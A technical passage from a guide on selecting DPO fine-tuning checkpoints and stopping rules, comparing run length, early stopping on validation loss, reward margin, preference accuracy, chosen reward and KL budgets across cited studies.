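A fixed length needs no evaluation beyond a final check, and other developers can reproduce it exactly. Evaluation can take a substantial share of the compute. The *Olmo 3* team used 10 to 20% of their compute for it while developing their 7B recipe. In the study by Mahadik and colleagues, benchmark runs on final and intermediate checkpoints, with two judges, took about 29% of the GPU time. A developer with the same starting model and data as a well-tuned recipe can use its run length without repeating the tuning.

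Most developers change at least one of the two, however, and Mahadik and colleagues found that good settings often stop working well after the change. From their smallest Qwen3 model to their largest, the learning rates with the highest average score across all benchmarks were 4, 8, 2, 1 and 0.4 millionths. The best rate for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was 20 times the best rate for the 14-billion-parameter one. The best β was 0.01 at every size, but this was the lowest value they tried, so a lower one might have done better.

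To measure how much reusing settings across model sizes hurts performance, the team compared nine combinations of learning rate and β that they had tried at every size. A learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ with β at 0.01 was the best of the nine for the two smallest models. At 4 billion parameters it was almost the worst, with a regret of 0.997, but at 8 billion its regret was only 0.287. Similarity in size is therefore a poor predictor of whether settings will transfer.

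The model family matters too. The team ranked the nine combinations for Qwen3 and Llama models of similar size, and the rank correlation was 0.67 for the smallest pair but −0.67 and −0.40 for the two larger pairs. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) similarly reports that Olmo 2 models needed much higher learning rates than those in the Tülu 3 recipe, which was designed for Llama 3.1. The best of the five rates tested for DPO was 2 × 10⁻⁶, four times the rate for the 8B Tülu 3 model.

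Mahadik and colleagues also repeated the nine combinations with UltraFeedback instead of their main dataset, starting from the same SFT checkpoints. The table shows the regret from using one dataset's best combination on the other.

| Model size (billion parameters) | Main dataset to UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback to main dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
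| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the two largest models, the best combination of learning rate and β on each dataset was the worst of the nine on the other. Part of the reason may be the length of the runs, since an epoch of UltraFeedback took only 469 updates. The best learning rate for these models was 1 × 10⁻⁶ on the main dataset and 4 × 10⁻⁶ on UltraFeedback. The learning rate times the number of updates was nearly the same in both cases (0.0020 and 0.0019), so the shorter runs may have needed larger steps. But the best β also differed, at 0.01 and 0.04, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the dataset from the effect of run length.

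All of these runs lasted one epoch, so they don't directly show how the best number of epochs changes, but they illustrate why a borrowed run length is risky. If the learning rate is several times too high for the new model, the responses may be at their best long before the end of the epoch.

### Midway checkpoints and the learning-rate schedule

The learning rate in a recipe is usually a peak value. In the runs of Mahadik and colleagues, it rose from zero to the peak over the first 10% of updates (the warmup) and then fell in a straight line to zero. For a run of T updates with a warmup of W, the rate at update t is

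- peak × t/W during the warmup
- peak × (T − t)/(T − W) afterwards

Developers decay the learning rate because each update depends on a small, random batch. At a high rate, the weights keep shifting to fit the most recent batches, and the smaller steps near the end let them settle. A checkpoint from the middle of the run was saved before the rate finished decaying, so it differs from the final checkpoint of a shorter run that saw the same number of pairs.

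These experiments use the AdamW optimiser, whose step size depends mainly on the learning rate. The sum of the learning rates over all updates is therefore a rough measure of how far training can move the weights. The table compares update 600 of a 2,031-update run with two complete runs that have the same peak learning rate, each with 128 pairs per update.

| | Update 600 of 2,031 | Complete run of 600 updates | Complete run of 910 updates |
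|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs seen | 76,800 | 76,800 | 116,480 |
| Learning rate at that point | 78% of peak | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of learning rates ÷ peak | 455 | 300 | 455 |

If the responses were best at update 600, a new run of 600 updates would probably stop short of that point, because the sum of its learning rates is a third smaller than the sum over the original run's first 600 updates. A run of about 910 updates is a closer match. This is a rule of thumb, since it ignores the noise the decay is meant to reduce and the extra pairs used in the longer run.

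Keeping the midway checkpoint makes sense when it is clearly better than the last one and another run would take a lot of compute. The developer has already tested its weights, whereas a new run might turn out differently. Retraining makes more sense when the learning rate was still high at the best checkpoint, or when the developer plans to use the recipe again. Tülu 3's 8B run took 10 hours on 8 H100 GPUs, and its 70B run took 19 hours on 64. At 45% of the original length, a second run would take about 36 GPU-hours for the 8B model and 545 for the 70B. After retraining, the developer should compare the new model with the midway checkpoint on the same prompts and keep the better one.

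Two other options take less compute. If the training software saved the optimiser's state with the weights, the developer can resume from just before the best checkpoint and lower the learning rate to zero over the next hundred or so updates. The developer can instead average the weights of neighbouring checkpoints, which also smooths out some of the noise. The *Olmo 3* team averaged the last three checkpoints when they trained their 32B model to handle long documents. That was a different stage of training, so it doesn't show that averaging works with DPO, but it is a reason to try it.

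### Which checkpoints to save

The list of candidates should include the SFT model, because DPO can make a model worse. In the Tülu 3 trials, the three-epoch run ended below its SFT checkpoint. Even a successful run can improve some scores and lower others. DPO raised the 7B Olmo 3 reasoning model's score on a 2025 mathematics competition from 57.6 to 62.7, but lowered its score on a test of following precise instructions from 77.9 to 75.9. A developer who cares most about following precise instructions might prefer the SFT model.

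The other checkpoints should be closer together in the first half of the epoch, where Rafailov and colleagues saw win rates peak at low β. The schedule also puts the larger steps early. In the 2,031-update example, the first half of the run accounts for 72% of the sum of the learning rates.

A reasonable plan is to save a checkpoint every 5% of the epoch up to the halfway point and every 10% after that. This gives 15 checkpoints, including the last one. For an 8-billion-parameter model in 16-bit precision, they take up about 240 gigabytes without the optimiser's state. The developer can evaluate a few first, then the ones around the best of those. Runs of several epochs also need later checkpoints, since the win rates Barla and colleagues measured kept rising for the first few epochs.

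### Using partial runs to choose the settings

Early checkpoints can also save money on choosing the learning rate and β. In experiments by Mahadik and colleagues, the ranking of runs after 600 updates, about 30% of the epoch, predicted the final ranking better for the smaller models. From the smallest model to the largest, the rank correlations were 0.85, 0.90, 0.85, 0.76 and 0.63. At 4 billion parameters, the run that led after 600 updates also finished best.

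Rankings can be unreliable before that. After 200 updates, the chat rankings for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models matched the final ones poorly, perhaps because the warmup was just ending. In the UltraFeedback runs, the correlation for the chat benchmarks at 1.7 billion parameters was 0.08 after 96 updates, about 20% of the epoch, and 0.72 after 144. For two of the three Llama models, the leader at 20% was the eventual winner. For the third, the eventual winner didn't take the lead until update 1,400.

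Given these results, it is sensible to drop the weakest settings early and let several of the others finish. If a developer trains ten combinations to 30% of an epoch and continues the best two to the end, the training adds up to 10 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.7 = 4.4 full runs instead of ten. The partial runs should follow the schedule of the full run, as they did in the study, because giving each one its own complete decay would test a different recipe.

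These rankings only help with choosing between runs, so the developer still has to decide how long the winning run should be.

### Patience rules on validation loss

Some fine-tuning services can choose the length automatically. Together AI's early-stopping option, available for both SFT and DPO, ends a job when the validation loss stops improving and keeps the checkpoint with the lowest loss. The customer sets the patience (the number of evaluations without improvement before the job ends) and gets a refund for the unused updates.

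In the documentation's example, a customer asks for five epochs, or 120 updates, with a patience of 2. The loss is lowest at update 48, the next two evaluations are no better, and the job stops at update 72. The service delivers the checkpoint from update 48, the end of the second epoch.

Early stopping counts the evaluations since the last new minimum in validation loss. Suppose the validation loss in a DPO run is 0.693, 0.640, 0.605, 0.585, 0.572 and 0.565 at successive evaluations. Each value is a new minimum, so the count resets to zero every time and never reaches the patience, even if the patience is only 1. The run continues to the end and the service delivers the last checkpoint, as it would have without early stopping. This happens even if the responses were best at the third evaluation, because the rule uses only the loss.

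Some training software lets the developer require a minimum improvement, so the rule can trigger while the loss is still falling slowly. But the size of an improvement depends on β. Suppose the gap between the two log-ratios of a pair widens from 0 to 6. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.437, but with β at 0.01 it falls only to 0.664. Only the first drop would meet a minimum of 0.05, although the model's probabilities have changed by the same amount in both cases.

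Over several epochs, the validation loss is more likely to rise, so the rule can trigger without a threshold. It may then trigger too early, as it probably would have in the experiments by Barla and colleagues.

Early stopping is still useful as protection against a failed run. Together AI's version, for example, also halts a job if the validation loss becomes infinite or undefined. But for choosing a checkpoint, it's safer to let a healthy run finish and save checkpoints along the way.

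## Stopping on reward margin, preference accuracy or chosen reward

DPO trainers log the reward margin, preference accuracy and chosen reward along with the loss at every evaluation. A developer can stop a run on any of these numbers without sampling text or paying for a judge. Like the loss, they are computed from the probabilities of stored responses, but they are sensitive to different changes in the model. For example, the chosen reward falls when the chosen responses become less likely, which can happen while the loss is still falling.

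### The rules as procedures

Each rule needs a set of held-out pairs, a fixed interval between evaluations, and the log-probability of every response under both the model being trained and the reference model.

| Rule | What the developer sets | When training stops | Checkpoint kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward margin | A threshold, such as 1.0 | The mean margin reaches the threshold | The one that reached it |
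| Preference accuracy | A minimum improvement and a patience | Accuracy has gone that many evaluations without improving by the minimum | The most accurate one, or the earliest if several tie |
| Chosen reward | Nothing, or a small tolerance | The mean chosen reward falls below zero | The last one before the fall |

The margin rule assumes that beyond some point the model separates the responses well enough and further training only exaggerates the difference. The accuracy rule assumes that the model has learned what it can once it stops ranking more pairs correctly. The chosen-reward rule treats a negative value as a sign that the model is unlearning good answers.

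These metrics have to be measured on pairs from outside the training set. Over several epochs a model can memorise its training pairs, which raises their margin and accuracy even if neither improves on new pairs. The chosen reward starts at exactly zero, so a slightly negative value at the first evaluation may be noise. It is safer to wait for two negative values in a row before stopping.

### Why a margin threshold doesn't carry over

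The reward margin includes the factor β, so a margin of 1.0 is a gap of 10 nats between the two log-ratios when β is 0.1 and 100 nats when β is 0.01. Training has then multiplied the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by about 22,000 in the first case and about 2.7 × 10⁴³ in the second.

The threshold does carry over in one sense, because under the Bradley–Terry model a margin of 1.0 always means a predicted 73% chance that the chosen response wins (σ(1) ≈ 0.73). A developer whose annotators agree about 73% of the time could defend 1.0 as the point where the predicted probability matches the agreement rate. But the validation loss already measures how well the model predicts the labels, and matching the agreement rate doesn't limit how far the model's own text has moved.

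Response length also changes the scale of the margin, because a log-ratio is a sum over tokens. Suppose the gap between the chosen and rejected log-ratios averages 0.05 nats per token, β is 0.1, and both responses in each pair are equally long. The margin is then 0.5 for responses of 100 tokens and 2.0 for responses of 400 tokens. A threshold of 1.0 would already have stopped the run on long responses but not the run on short ones, even though the gap per token is the same.

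The same average margin can also come with very different accuracy and loss. If every pair has a margin of 1.0, the accuracy is 100% and the loss is 0.31. If half the pairs have a margin of 4 and half have −2, the mean is still 1.0, but the accuracy is 50% and the loss is 1.07, which is worse than before training.

Dividing the gap by the number of tokens and leaving out β gives a figure in nats per token, which is easier to compare between runs, but the developer still can't tell from it which value goes with the best responses. *ξ-DPO* (2026) describes a variant of DPO whose training objective normalises the gap between the rewards so that β cancels and the margin always lies between −1 and 1. The developer sets a target margin on this scale, and the loss pulls pairs that exceed the target back towards it. Since the target belongs to a different loss, it can't serve as a threshold for the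 margin logged in an ordinary DPO run.

Keeping the checkpoint with the largest margin doesn't solve the problem either. In ordinary DPO, widening the margin of a correctly ordered pair always lowers the loss, so the mean margin tends to grow until the run ends and the rule keeps the last checkpoint. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) chose the checkpoint with the largest margin, but it used on-policy DPO, in which the model keeps writing new responses for new pairs. As the responses became more alike, the chosen and rejected ones grew nearly indistinguishable and accuracy on new pairs collapsed. The margin peaked before this collapse, so its peak could serve as a warning that the model was losing variety. With a fixed dataset, the pairs stay as easy to tell apart as before, so the margin gives no such warning.

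### Counting pairs after correcting for length

*Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that counts pairs instead of averaging their margins, which avoids the problems of scale. To estimate how much each of nine sources of preference data contributed to a trained model, the team trained on one source at a time, for up to three epochs, and chose a checkpoint after each source. They set aside a quarter of each source's training pool for this choice and a separate tenth of all the data for the final evaluation.

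For each pair they divide both log-ratios by the number of tokens in the response, T⁺ for the chosen one and T⁻ for the rejected one, and take the difference:

u = log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) / T⁺ − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)) / T⁻

They call u the update margin. The rule then works as follows:

1. Keep the checkpoint with the largest share of held-out pairs for which u is positive.
2. If several checkpoints tie, keep the one whose preference accuracy has improved most over the reference model's.
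3. If they still tie, keep the one with the largest mean u.

The accuracy in step 2 is presumably how often a model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, ignoring the reference model's probabilities, since step 1 already measures change from the reference model. Multiplying every u by the same β would not change which model is selected.

Length normalisation can change whether a pair counts as correct in preference accuracy, because a longer response can lose more log-probability in total but less per token. Suppose the chosen response has 100 tokens and a log-ratio of −10, while the rejected one has 400 tokens and a log-ratio of −30. The ordinary gap is −10 − (−30) = 20 nats, so the pair counts as correct. Per token, the chosen response has lost 0.100 nats and the rejected one 0.075, so u is −0.025 and the pair counts as incorrect.

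The rule is a sensible way to compare checkpoints on pairs of unequal length, but the study is about the value of data and doesn't test whether the rule finds the checkpoints that write the best responses. Most of the runs used IPO, and DPO appears only in additional experiments with models of 135 million and 0.5 billion parameters. A share of positive margins is also a form of preference accuracy, so it has the same weaknesses.

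### Preference accuracy and the quality of responses

Rafailov and colleagues plotted preference accuracy against win rate for their Pythia models and found little or no correlation under DPO and SLiC. Under IPO there was a weak positive correlation, but only because the larger models both ranked the held-out pairs more accurately and wrote better summaries. Among IPO models of the same size, higher accuracy didn't go with a higher win rate.

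This is better evidence than the team's similar plot for the loss. Accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, so unlike the loss, it is on the same scale for every β. Noise could still hide a weak relationship, because both the accuracy and the win rate come from only 256 prompts.

Preference accuracy can also reach its maximum almost at once. In *Self-Explore*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained three 7-billion-parameter models on their own correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems. Preference accuracy quickly approached 100%, which the team took as a possible sign that the models were exploiting the reward. The team tried two kinds of preference pairs. One kind set a whole correct solution against a whole incorrect one, and the other set a correct continuation against the first wrong step. One of the models, DeepSeek-Math, initially solved 34.82% of the problems in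 a difficult test set. DPO on whole solutions raised this to 34.92% and DPO on single steps raised it to 37.68%, although preference accuracy was nearly perfect in both cases.

The pairs also didn't measure how varied the solutions were. When Hwang and colleagues sampled 100 solutions per problem, the models trained with DPO produced less varied solutions than models with only supervised fine-tuning. The latter were more likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts. This matters to developers who plan further reinforcement learning, which needs some good responses to reinforce.

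*Thomson* (2026) checked for this loss of variety. Accuracy and reward margin both rose in two stages of DPO, which the paper interpreted as effective preference learning. It then measured the reward attainable with different numbers of sampled responses, on prompts held out from DPO. The final checkpoint beat the starting model for every number of samples, so the logged metrics and the sampled text both improved. The comparison covers only the start and the end, so an intermediate checkpoint might have been better still.

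*RecurSE* (2026) directly tested accuracy as a selection rule, using language models trained to grade answers against a rubric. It measured regret as the gap between the chosen checkpoint's score and the best score of any checkpoint, averaged over four test sets. For a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, selecting on validation accuracy alone led to a late checkpoint, at step 180, with a regret of 5.41 percentage points. This checkpoint was worse than the untrained model on two of the four test sets. A rule that also penalised a decline in the model's ability to rank answers came close to the best possible choice. These models were judges, so the size of the regret doesn't carry over to chat models trained with DPO, but the result shows that selecting on validation accuracy can lead to a checkpoint that has trained for too long.

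A model that ranks responses better can also write worse ones within DPO. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) compares two ways of sampling the training data for a DPO variant. One made the model better at ranking responses on the kind of data it had trained on, but worse at writing its own.

A plateau in accuracy is hard to detect. On 300 held-out pairs, one percentage point is three pairs, so a few borderline pairs can start or reset the patience count. Accuracy can also level off before the generated text has changed much. All pairs are tied at step 0, and a gap of 0.01 nats in favor of the chosen response is enough for a pair to count as correct. The model can then change a lot without changing the order of any pair.

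### A positive chosen reward as a sign of health

The main evidence for the chosen-reward rule comes from a customer-service agent. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (Tang, 2026) applied DPO to Qwen3.5-9B and tested it on tau2-bench, where an agent talks to a simulated customer and uses software tools to look up and change records. Tang compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and found the turn where they diverged. The successful action became the chosen response and the failed one the rejected response, which gave 161 pairs.

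Tang trained 16 configurations with different learning rates, values of β and run lengths, and tested them on the benchmark's 375 tasks. Three of them have published metrics:

| | Deployed model | "Overfit" model | "Catastrophic" model |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Updates | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Chosen reward | +0.03 | −0.28 | −1.16 |
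| Reward margin | 2.83 | 3.93 | 5.05 |
| Preference accuracy | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Result | Highest average score of the 16 | Banking score fell to 0.01 | Forgetting in airline and retail tasks |

Choosing the largest margin or the highest accuracy would have selected the catastrophic model. Tang concludes that, among the 16 configurations, a positive chosen reward was the most useful sign of a healthy checkpoint. The deployed and overfit models differ only in the number of updates, so they are almost two checkpoints of one run.

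Tang reports metrics for only three configurations, so readers can't check how often the rule was right. In those three, capping the margin at 3 would have worked just as well, because the margin rises steadily as the results get worse. The figures are therefore evidence against choosing the largest margin, but not against setting a limit on it. Tang also doesn't say whether the metrics come from training or validation pairs. In addition, +0.03 is barely above zero.

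The differences in benchmark scores are small too. DPO raised the average score from 0.338 to 0.355 on the tasks that had supplied the training pairs, and these scores have no error bars. The banking score fell from only 0.058 before DPO to 0.01, a difference of about five tasks out of 97.

Rafailov and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion for Reddit summaries. As the chosen reward on held-out pairs dropped, the win rate first rose, and it began to fall only after the drop had passed a certain size. They conclude that a falling probability of the chosen summaries isn't necessarily a problem in standard DPO training and is even required for improvement. The best models in these experiments had a negative chosen reward, so stopping when it fell to zero would have ended the runs before the win rate peaked.

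The two studies differ in ways that could explain the disagreement:

| | Reddit summaries | Customer-service agent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Fine-tuned on the summarization data | Qwen3.5-9B |
| Chosen responses | Summaries that people preferred | The model's own successful actions |
| Training | One pass over 92,000 pairs | About five to seven passes over 161 pairs, for the three models above |
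| Measure of quality | GPT-4's preferences | Completed tasks |

Whether the chosen log-ratio should be positive or negative depends partly on the starting model. Fine-tuning on the summarization data had already taught the Pythia models to write text like the chosen summaries. The average log-ratio of such text can hardly rise above zero, because it is approximately the negative of a KL divergence. Tang's chosen actions also came from the model itself, but Tang selected them because they succeeded where another attempt had failed, so training can still make them more likely. If the model makes the right tool call 60% of the time and training raises this to 80%, the call's log-ratio is log(0.8/0.6) ≈ 0.29.

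The number of passes also matters. Tang's models trained on a few pairs many times, so they could have memorised those pairs and become worse at other tasks. In that case the negative chosen reward would be a symptom of overfitting, and it might not mean the same thing in a single pass over a large dataset. Neither study varied these conditions separately, so this explanation is untested.

### When a falling chosen probability does harm

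DPO can make the chosen responses less likely while the margin grows, which researchers call likelihood displacement. The harm depends on the quality of the responses that gain the lost probability. In the example with three responses, the worst one gained it.

A summary usually has many good alternatives. The probability of any exact 40-word summary is tiny, and halving it, a drop of 0.69 nats, hardly matters if the model writes other accurate summaries instead. But a tool call may have only one correct form. If the model produces it 80% of the time before training, the same drop means it makes a wrong call 60% of the time instead of 20%. This explanation fits both sets of results, although neither study measured which responses gained the lost probability in its large models.

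Rafailov and colleagues measured where the lost probability went in their miniature language model, at β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. It gathered on a few of the unseen sequences rather than spreading evenly over them. If large models behave the same way, a developer has a good chance of spotting the problem in a small sample, because the same bad responses would keep appearing.

Displacement is also more likely when the two responses are nearly identical. The tokens before the first difference have the same probability in both responses, so they cancel out of the loss. After that difference, the responses often continue with the same words in almost the same context, so an update that makes those words less likely in the rejected response tends to make them less likely in the chosen one too. Tang discarded pairs whose actions were more than 80% similar, and Hwang and colleagues paired each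 correct solution with the incorrect one that differed from it most.

The size of the drop is harder to interpret than its sign because Tang's formula for the chosen reward leaves out β, which the usual definition includes. On geometric average, the catastrophic model made chosen actions about 2,300 times less likely if the published figures include β, or about three times less likely if they don't.

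A developer can get some idea of where the probability is going without generating text. Some datasets, such as UltraFeedback, contain several scored responses per prompt, but DPO uses only two of them, so the developer can compute the log-ratios of the others at each checkpoint. If the log-ratios of high-scoring responses hold steady while that of the chosen response falls, the loss of probability is probably harmless. If those of low-scoring responses rise, the developer has reason to read samples. This check covers only a few responses, so it can reveal harm but can't rule it out.

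### Using the numbers as alarms

Reward margin, preference accuracy and chosen reward don't reliably change direction at the checkpoint with the best responses. The margin usually keeps growing, the accuracy can level off early, and the chosen reward can cross zero well before response quality peaks. These metrics are more useful for detecting a broken run, and the trainer already computes them.

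| What the log shows | Possible cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy well below 50% | Reversed labels in either the training or the validation set | Read a few pairs from each |
| A margin still near zero long after warmup | A learning rate that is too low, or an error in how the code scales the margin | Compare the margin with the difference between the two rewards |
| Accuracy near 100% within a few evaluations | Overlap between the two sets, or an easy cue such as length | Remove duplicates and test how well length alone predicts the label |
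| A margin that grows on training pairs but not on held-out pairs | Memorisation | Sample from earlier checkpoints |
| A chosen reward that drops sharply while the margin grows | Probability moving to unseen responses | Sample from the checkpoints on both sides of the drop |

The last alarm is most urgent when there are few correct answers, as with tool calls, or when the run makes many passes over a small dataset. A gradual decline in chosen reward is normal for open-ended writing after SFT on the chosen responses.

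Some faults don't show up in any of these metrics. If someone reverses the labels in both the training and validation sets, the model learns to prefer the worse responses and held-out accuracy still rises. A mismatch between training and deployment can also go unnoticed. Tang's first version trained on pairs with a plain system prompt, but the deployed agent received a longer prompt with a plan for using its tools. DPO lowered that agent's average score from 0.349 to 0.296. Held-out pairs with the same plain prompt could not have revealed the mismatch.

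## Keeping the checkpoint within a KL budget

A KL budget is a fixed limit on a checkpoint's KL divergence from the reference model. The developer measures each checkpoint's KL on held-out prompts and keeps the last checkpoint below the limit. Keeping the last one makes sense because the KL rises almost steadily during a run, as Rafailov and colleagues found, and responses tend to improve until the model has moved too far from the reference.

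### Why β doesn't limit the KL

RLHF applies its KL penalty to responses sampled from the current model, so it penalizes drift from the reference model in whatever the current model generates. The DPO loss has no term for the model's own samples, and β only scales the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses in the dataset.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, work out how much of the penalty survives. For a small reward margin m, the DPO loss is approximately

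−log σ(m) ≈ 0.693 − m/2 + m²/8

The m/2 term favours a wider margin and the m²/8 term limits it. Nguyen and colleagues show that, because DPO's pairs are fixed, the squared term restrains the model only on responses like the stored ones and pushes probability towards responses outside the data. This push gets stronger as the model moves away from the reference. If the current model had written both responses in each pair, reducing the squared term would push the model in the same direction as reducing the KL.

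They checked this in a toy problem with four possible responses by comparing the directions of the two gradients. At high β the gradients nearly agreed. As β fell, their agreement dropped quickly and could turn negative, in which case the squared term increased the KL.

The restraint also disappears at large margins. At a margin of 1, the approximation gives a loss of 0.318, close to the true 0.313. At a margin of 4, it gives 0.693, the same as before training, while the true loss is 0.018 and continues to fall as the margin grows.

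A lower β doesn't guarantee a higher KL, because β also multiplies the gradient and a very low β slows training, as Kruzhilov (2026) points out in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*. He trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. The final KL was 0.54 nats per token at β = 0.01 and 0.83 at β = 0.002, but at β = 0.0005 the model hardly changed.

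His explanation is that training on a pair effectively stops once its gradient falls to some small tolerance τ. The gap between the two log-ratios at that point is

gap = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1)

if β is above 2τ, and zero otherwise. With τ at 0.0006, close to his estimates, the formula gives a gap of 0 for β at 0.001, 424 nats at 0.002, 275 at 0.01 and 51 at 0.1. The peak is at a β of about 4.6τ.

Most DPO runs use AdamW, which rescales the gradients and hides much of this effect. Kruzhilov saw the slowdown under AdamW too, but at very small values of β. Within the usual range, a lower β tends to give a higher final KL, as it did in the Pythia runs. But β stays constant while the KL climbs from one checkpoint to the next, so a developer can't use β to decide where to stop.

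### Estimating the KL from samples

The KL needs responses from the checkpoint itself:

1. Choose a few hundred held-out prompts and use the same ones for every checkpoint.
2. Sample one response per prompt at temperature 1, without restricting the choice to the most probable tokens.
3. Run each prompt and response through both the checkpoint and the reference model, and record the log-probability of every response token, including the one that ends the response.
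4. Subtract the reference model's log-probability from the checkpoint's at each token, and add up the differences. The sum is the log-ratio of the response.
5. Average the log-ratios over the prompts.

The standard error is the standard deviation of the log-ratios divided by the square root of the number of prompts. If the log-ratios have a standard deviation of 16 nats, 256 prompts give a standard error of 1 nat, which matters when the budget is 7 or 8 nats. Individual log-ratios can be negative even though the true KL is never negative.

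Both models should run at the same numerical precision. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a study of length-normalised DPO combined with SFT, reports that the final checkpoint's mean margin on the same 20 pairs was 7.5 with 4-bit weights and 3.0 with 16-bit weights. The KL depends on the same kind of log-probabilities, so it can have the same error.

There is a less noisy estimate. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) proposes replacing the log-ratio of each sampled token with the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions at that position:

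Σ over tokens v of π(v | x, y so far) · log( π(v | x, y so far) / π₀(v | x, y so far) )

The developer sums these values along each sampled response and averages over prompts as before. The result has the same expected value as the simple estimate, but without the noise from drawing a single token at each position. Some noise remains because the earlier tokens are still a random sample. This technique, called Rao–Blackwellization, is well known in statistics but was not widely used in RLHF when the paper appeared.

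Suppose that at every position the checkpoint samples one of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the reference model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The log-ratio of a sampled token is then either 0.405 or −1.386, and the exact KL is 0.226 per token. The table shows the estimates for one 100-token response.

| Estimate | Expected value (nats) | Standard deviation (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled log-ratios, temperature 1 | 22.6 | 5.4 |
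| Exact KL at each token, temperature 1 | 22.6 | 0 |
| Sampled log-ratios, temperature 0.7 | 33.1 | 3.6 |
| Sampled log-ratios, temperature 0 | 40.5 | 0 |

The exact method has no noise in this example because every position is identical. In real text, its estimate varies between responses, but usually less than the simple estimate does.

The exact method takes the same number of passes through the models but needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary at each position. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and a 300-token response, that is 45 million numbers per model, so the code should process the text in chunks. The method won't work with an inference service that returns probabilities for only the few most likely tokens.

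Nguyen and colleagues also reduce noise by adding a correction to each log-ratio. The correction should be π₀(y|x)/π(y|x) − 1, which averages zero over the checkpoint's samples. Their appendix inverts the ratio, so a response with a log-ratio of 10 would contribute about 22,000 nats instead of 9. This is probably a misprint, since the KL values they report are far smaller. Even the correct version does little to reduce noise for whole responses when the model has moved far from the reference model. The ratio is then close to zero for almost every sample, so the correction subtracts about 1 nat from each of them, and only very rare samples bring its average back to zero.

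### Temperature and response length

The last two rows of the table show the effect of sampling at a lower temperature while still computing the log-probabilities at temperature 1. The result is no longer a KL divergence, and it can be too high, as in the example, or too low. If the two models swapped their probabilities, the true KL would be 0.311 nats per token, but sampling at temperature 0 would give −0.405, and a KL divergence cannot be negative.

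Developers often judge responses sampled at the temperature they plan to use in deployment. Nguyen and colleagues sampled theirs at 0.7 and also limited the choice of tokens. Such samples are fine for measuring the win rate, but estimating the KL requires a separate set sampled at temperature 1.

The KL of a response is a sum over its tokens, so it grows with length. At 0.1 nats per token, a 40-token summary has a KL of 4 nats and a 400-token answer has 40. Almost every checkpoint of a chat model would therefore exceed a budget taken from a summarization task. DPO also often makes responses longer, which can raise the total even when the KL per token stays the same.

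Logging both the total KL and the KL per token helps separate the effect of longer responses from that of greater divergence per token. The limit on response length should also be the same for every checkpoint, because text beyond the limit doesn't count towards the KL.

### The chosen reward as a cheap substitute

The KL used so far averages the log-ratio over the checkpoint's own responses. Researchers call it the reverse KL. The forward KL, KL(π₀ ‖ π), averages over the reference model's responses instead:

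KL(π₀ ‖ π) = E over x, y ~ π₀(·|x) of log( π₀(y|x) / π(y|x) )

If the chosen responses resemble what the reference model would write, −(chosen reward)/β on held-out pairs approximates the forward KL without extra computation. With β at 0.1, a chosen reward of −0.8 would mean a forward KL of about 8 nats.

The condition roughly held for the Reddit summaries, where the win rate rose and fell with the square root of this estimate much as it did with the reverse KL. A developer with a similar setup could base the budget on the chosen reward, provided the limit also comes from this kind of curve.

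The approximation fails when the chosen responses are better than the reference model's typical output or come from other models. In Tang's customer-service experiment, the deployed model had a positive chosen reward, so the approximation would give a negative KL.

The earlier three-response example shows the same problem. The reference model assigned probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to A, B and C, β was 1, and A was the only chosen response.

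| | Second checkpoint | Third checkpoint | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Forward KL | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| −(chosen reward)/β | −0.41 | 0.29 | −0.81 |
| Expected quality | 0.75 | 0.315 | 0.945 |

The substitute is negative for two of the three models because A alone doesn't represent what the reference model writes. The table also shows that the budget itself has a weakness, which is that KL measures how far a model has moved but not whether its responses have improved. The comparison model writes by far the best responses and the third checkpoint writes the worst, but their KL values are similar, and a limit of 0.5 nats would reject both.

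Even an accurate forward KL can be small when the checkpoint often produces responses that the reference model almost never writes. Suppose a checkpoint gives half its probability to a response that the reference model writes once in a million samples, and halves the probability of everything else. The forward KL is only 0.69 nats, because the reference model's usual responses have each become half as likely. The reverse KL is 6.2 nats, because half of the checkpoint's samples are that one rare response.

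Measurements on stored text can also level off. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* tracked the KL per token on the reference answers for an information-extraction task, averaged over eight training runs. The KL rose from 0.022 nats at the first saved checkpoint to 0.083 at the third, then stayed nearly flat at 0.082 while the margin grew from about 5 to 7. Drift on other tasks may be larger, according to the paper. A budget on this measure could not have separated the last two checkpoints, even if the text they generated differed.

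### Fitting the curve and finding its peak

To set the budget, a developer needs at least one run in which a judge has scored the responses of several checkpoints. Rafailov and colleagues related the win rate to the KL with a formula from earlier work on RLHF, which uses the square root of the KL, d = √KL:

R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

Here a and b are constants to fit. The formula gives zero at d = 0, so it suits the gain in win rate over the reference model better than the win rate itself.

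The gain is highest where the derivative, a − b − b·log d, is zero. The peak is therefore at

d* = exp(a/b − 1)

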